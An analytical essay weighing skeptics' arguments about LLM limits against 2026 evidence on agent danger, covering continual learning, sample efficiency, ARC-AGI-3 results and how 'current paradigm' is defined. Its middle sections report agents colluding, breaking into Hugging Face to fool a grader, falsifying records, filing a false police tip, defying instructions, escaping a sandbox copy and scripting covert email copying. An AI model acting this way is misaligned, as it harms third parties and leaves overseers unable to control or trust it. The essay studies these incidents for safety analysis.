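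Smaller models in the same family, with 4 and 9 billion weights, added random noise to themselves and stopped working. The 9-billion model submitted its edit anyway, and its score on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues infer that the ability appears as models get larger. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one family and very few sessions for each size. If they are right, much larger models could be considerably better at it, but nobody has published a test of this.

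### How far forgetting protects people

An agent that wanted to carry out a harmful plan over several months would have to preserve the plan between sessions. A person can keep a plan in her head, where nobody else can see it, but an LLM with fixed weights can carry over only what was in the weights at release or what it or its harness has stored. If an inclination to cause harm is in the weights, every copy has it from the first day, and testers can run the model thousands of times to look for it. If the plan is in stored notes, people can read and delete it. These protections would be weaker in an agent whose weights changed as it worked.

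Overseeing an agent through its notes only works if somebody checks them and knows where they are. A plan needs very little memory, since a single page could record what the agent has done, which accounts it can use and what to do next. In the SCLATE tests, one model recovered rules from earlier sessions without any memory system, by using a tool the other models rarely used. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack shared information on a message board that nobody had approved. Notes can also be hard to read, as Astra's private shorthand in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests. Copies of one model might agree on a plan without notes, because the same weights in a similar situation tend to produce similar reasoning.

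Fixed weights are a better protection against agents that build up new skills. Notes transfer facts well, such as where a database keeps its prices, but the benchmark results suggest that they transfer much less of what people learn by practice. An agent that hardly improves after many hands of poker against the same opponents may also be slow to learn how a company's security team reacts. Byrnes goes further and doubts that notes can ever take a model much beyond the concepts in its weights. On either view, an agent's skills after a year of use would be close to its skills at release, which developers can test before anyone uses it. The agent might still be dangerous if it was already good enough at breaking into computers at release.

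### Drift after testing

Developers would learn less from testing an agent before release if its weights kept changing afterward. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* says researchers have mostly not explored which current safety techniques would work less well for such agents.

The pace of updates alone would make safety testing difficult. A developer that updated its model every five hours would release about 1,750 versions a year, and a safety test that took a week could cover only 52 of them. If each update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious fault that quick checks missed, the chance of at least one such fault within the year would be about 83%. If each customer's agent learned separately, the developer would have as many models to test as customers. If all the copies shared what they learned, the developer would have only one model to test, but anything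 harmful it learned from one customer would affect all of them.

Developers can't assume that small updates are safe either. Astra's edit to one weight in 6,000 multiplied a model's score by six, and noise in eight rows of one matrix reduced another model's score to zero. Both changes affected mathematics scores, which are easy to check. An equally small change could make a model slightly more willing to deceive its users, and a test of accuracy would miss it. Forgetting adds to the risk because a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so training on new material could unintentionally weaken it.

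Fan and colleagues want a person to approve each new version a model makes of itself, after checks for safety as well as performance. The Rio Times points out that their own experiment checked only accuracy and whether answers finished. Some of these methods would make approval easier than ordinary training does. Fan and colleagues' model writes its edits as short programs that an engineer can read and undo, and SEAL's lessons are plain text. But someone who reads a lesson still can't tell how it will affect the rest of the model. In SEAL, for example, the model gradually lost passages it had learned earlier.

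Agents that keep notes already drift in a milder way. Asawa and colleagues found that stored notes introduced false generalisations and outdated beliefs, so an agent can behave differently in its third month than it did in testing, even with the same weights. An operator can delete the notes to get the tested agent back. With weight updates, getting it back would mean giving up everything the agent had learned since its last full test, which a company that relied on those skills would be reluctant to do.

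No published method yet lets a frontier model gain lasting skills from its own work without damaging its other skills. Laboratories want such a method because an agent that improved on the job would be worth far more to customers, so skeptics who find reassurance in fixed weights are relying on a limitation that companies are trying to remove. Developers could keep part of the protection, for example by letting agents with access to sensitive systems learn only through notes that people can read. They would give up a lot of performance if weight updates turn out to work much better than notes.

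## How much data machines and people need to learn

An LLM with fixed weights does most of its learning before release, and it needs far more data than a person does. Children speak fluently by about the age of five after hearing some tens of millions of words, while developers train leading LLMs on trillions. LeCun makes the same argument about physical skills with his example of the teenage driver. Many skeptics conclude that brains use some principle of learning that deep learning lacks, and that more training data masks this problem without fixing it.

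### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, gave this idea a precise form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure allows for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from those it practised on. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after a thousand. By this measure the second is more intelligent, unless its programmers gave it a library of openings, which counts as a prior. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence on this view because developers with unlimited data can "buy" skill, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* puts it.

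*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Defining intelligence as efficient learning also has a practical drawback for anyone worried about danger, because a system that learned a harmful skill slowly can use it as well as one that learned it quickly. Efficiency matters when the system faces a new kind of task.

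### Counting words and counting bytes

The size of the gap depends on the unit. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so at 5 million a year a four-year-old has heard 20 million. The 20 to 30 trillion tokens that LeCun gives for a typical LLM come to about 15 to 22 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. LeCun's own comparison counts bytes arriving through the eyes. A third way of counting starts from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), in which Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour, from typing to memory contests, conveys only about 10 bits a second. If that were also the most a child could take in, 16,000 waking hours would give

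16,000 × 3,600 × 10 bits ≈ 5.8 × 10⁸ bits ≈ 72 megabytes.

| Unit | Child of four | Typical LLM | Who has had more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 million | 15–22 trillion | LLM, by 750,000 to 1.1 million times |
| Bytes through the eyes, or of text | 115 terabytes | 60–90 terabytes | Child, by 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Bytes at 10 bits a second, or of text | 72 megabytes | 60–90 terabytes | LLM, by about a million times |

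None of these counts measures how much data each learner could have used. The 10-bit figure is probably too low, since a child can learn from a scene without reacting to it. LeCun's figure has a worse problem as an explanation of human learning, because children who are blind from birth receive nothing useful through the optic nerve and still learn to talk and to reason about the world. So for language, the gap is real and very large. For clearing a table, where sight and touch matter more, LeCun's count is more plausible, and it suggests that LLMs have had too little of the right data.

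### What evolution had already done

A common reply is that a newborn's brain is unlike a network with random weights, because evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years. Karpathy made a version of this point to Patel when he called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system a starting point for learning other things. On this view, the trillions of tokens correspond to evolution and childhood together, and a comparison of people with LLMs should look at how fast each learns a new task afterward.

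The small size of the genome, which Byrnes also relies on, limits this reply. Three billion letters at two bits each make about 750 megabytes, roughly a hundred-thousandth of an LLM's training text, and only part of that concerns the brain. Evolution must therefore have passed on mostly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Sutskever made the same point in his interview with Patel. He granted that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but said that reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared anyone. If people learn even these quickly and robustly, he thought, they probably have a better learning algorithm.

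Some of that speed comes from experience, though. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, had people play a simple game that took them about two minutes to finish. When the researchers masked the visual cues that players use to distinguish objects from background, the time rose to more than 20 minutes. LLMs also learn faster with prior training. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 example sentences of Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people speak. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. It learned Kalamang from a few hundred thousand tokens, after needing trillions to learn its first languages.

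### Training on a child's budget

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has directly tested how well deep learning works with little data. Teams train language models on at most 100 million words, a generous estimate of what a child hears before the teenage years, or on only 10 million. Much of the text is transcribed speech. One test measures whether a model can identify the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks".

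According to the organisers' report on the first year of BabyLM, by Alex Warstadt and colleagues, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the material from easy to hard, mostly without success. In the second year the organisers added a track with images, where no entry beat their baseline models. This is weak evidence against the idea that language models need so much text because they can't see. The organisers also found that entries using more computation on the same text tended to score higher. A network can apparently learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. Training on trillions more words seems to add knowledge and the ability to reason across many subjects, and in both of these a BabyLM model is far behind a ten-year-old.

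Progress on Atari video games has been greater. The standard test of efficient learning covers 26 games and allows 100,000 moves in each, which is 400,000 frames or a little under two hours of play. DQN, the system that made deep reinforcement learning famous in 2015, used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which reached a median score of 109% within the two-hour limit, on a scale where random play scores 0% and human testers who had also practised for about two hours score 100%.

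EfficientZero started from random weights, so it had no help from evolution or pretraining. It learned a model of each game and used it to search ahead before moving. LeCun recommends this kind of design, and here it was built entirely with deep learning. The 500-fold reduction in data took about six years. But EfficientZero had to start from scratch on each game, and a median score can hide games it still played poorly.

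Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports similar efficiency on puzzles. The company trained a network of 75 million weights on ARC data alone, using one chip for a little over four hours. The network solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in the first ARC test, but scored only about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's engineers had built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the network, which would count as a human-supplied prior under Chollet's definition.

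### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how fast a system learns something new given what it already knows, which the argument about evolution leaves open. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the upcoming test as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

The test consists of 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that a player needs only basic notions such as objects that persist, simple geometry and things that pursue goals. An easy opening level shows how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

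Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical person would fail at some of them. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions, h, among the people who completed it. An agent that needs a actions scores

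S = (h/a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. Twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the median number of human actions.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent that finished only the opening level of each five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7%, so the models of that month were failing even most of the opening levels. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores rose in the second half of the year. The July scores below are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Those for October and November are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model, with no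 harness given.

| Month (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not named | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not named | 97.72% |
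| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not named | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not named | 100.00% |

Smaller models are still far behind on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which the start-up Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.55% on that test, compared with 96.5% on the first ARC test.

### Why another harness gave 99.9%

The Standard harness keeps a model's notes but discards its hidden reasoning after every action. The Provider Adapter harness, which for Astra means OpenAI's memory system, also keeps the reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long conversation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much these features mattered. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder's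 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it left such settings out of its official scores so that it could compare companies' models on equal terms. It now reports scores from both harnesses.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a widely shared comparison that set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard scores are the right ones for judging progress between models, but the adapter scores seem better for comparing models with people, since a human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago.

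On that comparison, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI would need more exploration than people even when it solved a game. It found instead that a frontier model tends either to miss a game's mechanics altogether or, once it grasps them, to use about as few actions as a person.

The victory is less impressive than it looks, for several reasons. The human players earned a bonus for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves, so they had little reason to think long before acting. The score also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its participants less than $20 a game. Astra replaced experience with computation. An employer with a costly or dangerous task might pay for that, but it isn't the same as learning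 as cheaply as a person does. Laboratories could also have trained their models on thousands of invented games of the same kind. ARC Prize made its private games unlike the public ones to make such training less useful, but it can't inspect anyone's training data. It suspects that something similar happened with its earlier tests, because a Gemini model used the right number for each colour without being told which number stood for which.

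The models' early failures may have exaggerated the human advantage. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games as short strings of text to remove the burden of vision and spatial reasoning. People averaged 47 steps per level and Gemini averaged 29, but the medians were close, at 23 for people and 24 for Gemini. Five games is a small sample, and the copies were rough because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. ARC Prize disputes that perception was the obstacle. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, which shows that it could see the grid well enough, though it stayed at 0% on another with the same harness.

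Physical tasks are harder. In a test that the firm Artificial Analysis released on 25 November, nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before facing rooms with a changed layout and lighting. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. All nine models crossed a warehouse easily, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. Grasping was the main difficulty, so the robot's hands and the available controls may explain part of the failure. Still, five practice runs would be plenty for the eight-year-old in LeCun's example, and a model from the family that mastered ARC-AGI-3 could not learn the skill from them.

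### Whether slow learning limits the danger

A laboratory pays once to train a model and can then copy it. If it trains a model on 20 trillion tokens and runs a million copies, that is 20 million tokens of training per copy, or about 15 million words, which is less than a four-year-old has heard. People can't copy skills this way, so every surgeon has to go through medical school. Where developers can get enough data or practice, poor sample efficiency therefore makes a skill more expensive to train but no weaker.

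AI systems can get the data they need for most work on computers. A simulator ran DQN's 39 days of play in much less time, and a developer who wants a better hacking agent can generate thousands of practice targets and have a program check each attempt. Skeptics are right that machines need more data than people, but that offers almost no protection for this kind of work.

Slow learning is a greater obstacle where practice is scarce. Nobody can rehearse seizing a country's institutions a million times, and a simulation would be only as accurate as its designers' guesses about how people would respond. An agent attempting this would have to learn from very few events, against opponents who were also learning. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a poor test of this ability, because their rules are fixed and nothing changes while the player thinks. Asawa and colleagues' poker results are more relevant,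 and in them experience barely helped. Even so, an agent that could succeed without learning much, because it already had the passwords or the money, would not be held up much by learning slowly.

Faster learning would also weaken one current safeguard. Some developers remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making pathogens, from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data lacked this knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training, but could still use the information when it appeared in their context window. The better a model learns from a few pages, the less protection this filtering provides.

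## Whether danger requires the missing abilities

Skeptics claim that dangerous autonomy requires the abilities they find missing in LLMs. Critics have mostly accepted this and argued over whether present systems have these abilities. But the abilities a system needs depend on the harm. A tool that helps a thief needs much less than a system that has to defeat everyone who tries to switch it off.

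Danger from AI has three thresholds. An AI system can enable someone to cause damage that would otherwise be beyond them. It can cause serious harm that nobody told it to cause. And it can take lasting control, so that people can no longer stop or correct it. Only a system capable of lasting control is a dangerous general agent.

### What each threshold requires

People who use AI to do harm supply most of the missing abilities themselves. They pick the target, make the plan, notice when the model is wrong and remember what happened yesterday. The model only has to be good at one thing, such as writing code that breaks into computers, and it can fail often if it is easy to try again. Unreliable advice is much less useful where a mistake is expensive or dangerous, as in a laboratory.

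An agent that does serious harm unprompted has to carry out a long series of actions and recover from its own errors. It also needs access to something valuable, and it has to keep pursuing its task beyond what its instructions allow, but it doesn't need a hostile aim. Poor foresight may even make this kind of harm more likely, as LeCun suggested at Brown.

Lasting control is much harder because people fight back. An agent would need computers and money that its developer couldn't cut off. It would have to anticipate security staff, police and governments, and adapt to them for months while staying hidden or becoming too strong to stop. This seems to require roughly the abilities that skeptics say are missing. The main exception is the gradual handover that Karpathy fears, since an agent needs less skill to keep power that people have given it.

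The table applies this reasoning to each ability on the skeptics' list. The entries are judgments, and no experiment has established them.

| Ability | Helping people do harm | Serious harm without being told | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Of one technical field | Of the systems it acts on | Also of people and institutions |
| Planning | The person can do it | Over hours or days | Over months, against opponents |
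| Continual learning | Not needed | Shared notes can replace it | Probably needed, unless the agent starts with enough skill |
| Sample efficiency | Not needed | Matters little | Matters where nobody can practise |
| Reliability | Can be low if failures are cheap | Can be low if failures are cheap | High, especially at avoiding detection |

### Help for human attackers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. The framework's 2025 version reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A company's rating of its own product is weak evidence, and LeCun thinks laboratories exaggerate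 the dangers of their models. But the rating costs OpenAI business, because the company has restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

According to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Criminals could have used the same ability to attack those sites. The magazine also relays USA Today's account of an FBI alert of 13 November, which warned that hackers were using an open-source AI tool to automate break-ins, from scouting the target to stealing the data. Although the alert doesn't establish that the tool lets novices do what only experts could do before, it shows that criminals already find current systems useful without continual learning.

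### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The designers of the exercises estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible because the specified flaw does not allow a break-in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

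In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Many agents, mostly those with impossible exercises, looked for ways to cheat and found they could exchange messages. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that gave them access to private databases and code.

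Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed that a grader would read their records and reject answers obtained this way. They therefore looked for a way to fool the grader, and many broke into Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have submitted the answer on the first night and received full marks.

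This mistake supports the skeptics' view that LLM-based agents have unreliable models of their surroundings. It also undermines the reassurance skeptics take from that view, because agents that understood the grader better would have had no reason to attack anyone.

The agents also cooperated in ways that helped the group at their own expense. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise but would give the other agents information about the grader. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. But the researchers could not tell how much of the cooperation was useful, and the agents had not fooled the grader by 13 July. Some of the theories the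 agents developed together were wrong, including their confident forecasts of when their computers would restart.

The agents' projects outlasted individual agents. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July while investigating an outage and restarted its tests the next day. By 8 July the agents had built another. Ten hours after the main board opened, its founder passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others. No agent's weights changed, but the group accumulated knowledge for days, so shared notes were a good enough substitute for continual learning in a project of this length.

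### Whether the agents did what they were asked

LeCun's explanation is that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that OpenAI put them in badly designed sandboxes. According to Forlini, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view and held OpenAI's management responsible.

Much of the record supports them, and a more careful company could probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI told its agents to hack, gave many of them impossible exercises, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking by its public models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Willison's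 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

There was also little sign of malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped write his company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, but nothing in them suggests hostility to people.

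LeCun's claim about the instructions is harder to defend. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this limit at length and worked hard to get around it. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its exercise. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. One declined because it judged the activity malicious. Another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access.

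Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records. The tests were all small, and whenever the agents gave a reason for altering records, it was to fool the automatic grader rather than people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

OpenAI also disagrees with LeCun. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and traced the behavior to May, more than two months before the break-in.

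The agents pursued a high score, which is what reinforcement learning rewards, so LeCun is right if "asked" means what the training encouraged. But an employee who robs the examiner to pass a test has not done what the employer asked. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, starts from nearly the same description and reaches the opposite conclusion. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he said in September, according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton fears that such systems will derive subgoals that lead them to get rid of people, even if nobody intends harm. The July agents derived a harmful subgoal, though a far smaller one, when they broke into another company to pass a test.

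The investigation was limited because OpenAI chose its dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and did not let the investigators query the research model behind about 95% of the attackers. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model was behind the other 5%. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so their account may be too favorable to them.

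### Where the two explanations predict different things

If bad sandboxes alone caused the break-in, better engineering should nearly end such incidents. If the agents' training is also to blame, better engineering should reduce successful escapes, but agents would keep trying. To tell which explanation is right, laboratories have to count attempted escapes as well as successful ones.

Anthropic's first disclosure supports LeCun's position. According to Anadolu Agency, the company said in July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and a test that exposes real companies to a hacking agent is badly built regardless of the agent's motives.

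The disclosure that followed on 9 October fits his explanation less well. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit. A leaky sandbox may explain how an agent could reach the form, but not why it submitted the form against instructions.

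In September, The Next Web reported on simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, running without OpenAI's hacking filters, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Poor containment cannot easily explain such a large difference. But a more skilled model would complete more attacks even if both models attempted them equally often, so the comparison doesn't show that Astra was more inclined to attack.

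In an October experiment on persistence, Trajectory Labs, a company that studies AI agents, told about 40 agents to obtain official answers to problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to stop or give up. Nobody told the agents to hack anything, but they probed Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and posed as staff. Epoch then set up a decoy and a hotline through which agents could write to its employees, and within three hours it had recorded 36,411 requests and 487 messages. When the researchers switched to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and returned to the real one. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays the story from BleepingComputer, notes that only Trajectory Labs has identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

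LeCun can fairly say that these agents were following an order to persist. But the local copy was a form of containment, and some agents treated it as an obstacle. An engineer who assumes an agent will stay contained would build a weaker barrier than one who expects it to try to escape.

A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November fits neither explanation well. After a context reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI suspects a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but is not sure. If that is the cause, the agent was neither following an order nor seeking a higher score, and its developers could not have predicted the behavior from its task.

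Public incident reports have too little detail to settle whether danger requires the missing abilities. Manifold Security, an AI security company, had listed 59 incidents by 30 October in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and only 12% named the exact model and version. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, so the list probably misses many of the autumn's cases.

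LeCun's reassurance has become harder to maintain. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) quotes him as saying that people "are not stupid enough" to give vast power to systems they have not tested thoroughly in sandboxes. OpenAI was testing its agents in July, not releasing them, but they did the damage during the test. If leading laboratories build sandboxes as badly as LeCun says, his confidence has to rest on the laboratories improving quickly or on the agents being weak.

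### What the agents did not gain

In a September report, a United Nations scientific panel on AI described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control for some days in July. Its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July. By then, agents had compromised more of its infrastructure. In November, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, cited the episode as a "significant loss of control".

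Lasting control would have required much more. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. The attack had faded by then because all eleven leading coordinators had stopped running early on 12 July, probably for reasons outside their control. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers and budgets throughout, and nobody has reported that any of them kept money, hardware or a working copy of itself. Many had volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, which suggests that self-preservation was not a strong motive for them.

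The agents also went unnoticed for only about eleven days after the main message board opened. Hiding for a year would be much harder, because each further action could expose them.

Hacking also suits current AI systems unusually well because it is all text and code and gives quick feedback. 박 reported that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those two exceptions cover most of what the July agents did. The agents hardly had to deal with people. When one agent considered emailing a researcher for access to private data, it noted that this might count as manipulation and asked the other agents for permission.

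The evidence therefore shows that AI systems can help people do harm, at least in hacking. It also shows that they can do serious harm without instruction, if breaking into companies and private data counts as serious, although the damage so far is far from catastrophic. In both cases the systems lacked much of what the skeptics consider essential. The evidence does not show that AI systems can gain lasting control, for which the missing abilities probably still matter.

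It is unclear how close these agents came to doing something worse, because the investigation did not cover whether they would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances. In late July, just before agreeing with OpenAI on the scope of its own inquiry, METR had urged investigations that would test this and trace such behavior to the training that produced it. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

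## What counts as the current paradigm

Skeptics claim that continuing with current methods will not produce dangerous general agents, but they disagree about which methods count as current. For example, a reasoning model that loses track of the moves in a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle can solve it by writing and running a short program. Observers will disagree about whether the current paradigm or conventional software solved the puzzle.

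### Four readings

People use "the current paradigm" in at least four senses, and each sense includes everything in the one above it.

- **Scaled text prediction** means larger networks that learn from more text. GPT-3 is the standard example.
- **Reasoning models** add reinforcement learning and written chains of thought. OpenAI's o1 is an example.
- **Agents with tools** add a harness in which the model can run code, search and keep notes. Claude Code is an example, and so are the agents that broke into Hugging Face.
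- **Deep learning** covers any system that learns mainly through many-layered neural networks, whatever data it learns from and whatever software surrounds it.

The table lists three systems and shows how each one, if it turned out to be a dangerous general agent, would affect the claim that the current paradigm will not produce such an agent.

| Meaning of "the current paradigm" | If a reasoning model without tools succeeded | If an agent with tools succeeded | If a world model trained on video succeeded |
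|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled text prediction | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Reasoning models | Refuted | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Agents with tools | Refuted | Refuted | Unaffected |
| Deep learning | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

Skepticism that current methods will produce dangerous general agents is easiest to defend when "current methods" means scaled text prediction, and few people now dispute that version. But it gives almost no reason to think danger is distant, because no leading company relies on text prediction alone. To reach that conclusion, a skeptic has to defend the claim at least for agents with tools, since companies are already building and running them.

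LeCun defends the claim for agents with tools, because a harness does not change how the LLM inside it makes predictions. He would count a system that predicts abstract descriptions of the next state as a departure from the current paradigm. But he expects to build such a system from neural networks, so he does not extend the claim to deep learning as a whole. LeCun was among those who publicly ridiculed Marcus's 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall".

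Marcus objects to neural networks that work without explicit symbols and rules, no matter how developers train them. In his view, an agent that runs code already departs from the current paradigm, but a purely neural world model would not. He and LeCun would therefore disagree about which of these systems had refuted the claim that current methods won't produce dangerous general agents.

Alexander treats the difference between the current paradigm and a new one as a matter of degree. In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, he arranges AI methods in an evolutionary tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's LLMs. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning too. To place AGI on the tree, skeptics have to say how large a change they think is necessary. But ancestry is an imperfect guide to ability, since reasoning models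 branched off only in 2024 and can do much that earlier chatbots could not.

### Is Claude Code a language model?

In April 2026, after Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the product is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. His main evidence was a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points, where if-then rules determine what the program does next. He also counted any call to run code as symbolic AI. He credited Claude Code's success to this combination rather than to scaling, and declared that the paradigm had changed.

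Critics replied that nearly all software consists of if-then rules. They see Claude Code as an LLM with ordinary software around it that organises calls to the model. One reader of the essay pointed out that OpenAI was already checking GPT-3's output with simple text matching. If that makes a system neurosymbolic, companies have never sold a pure LLM.

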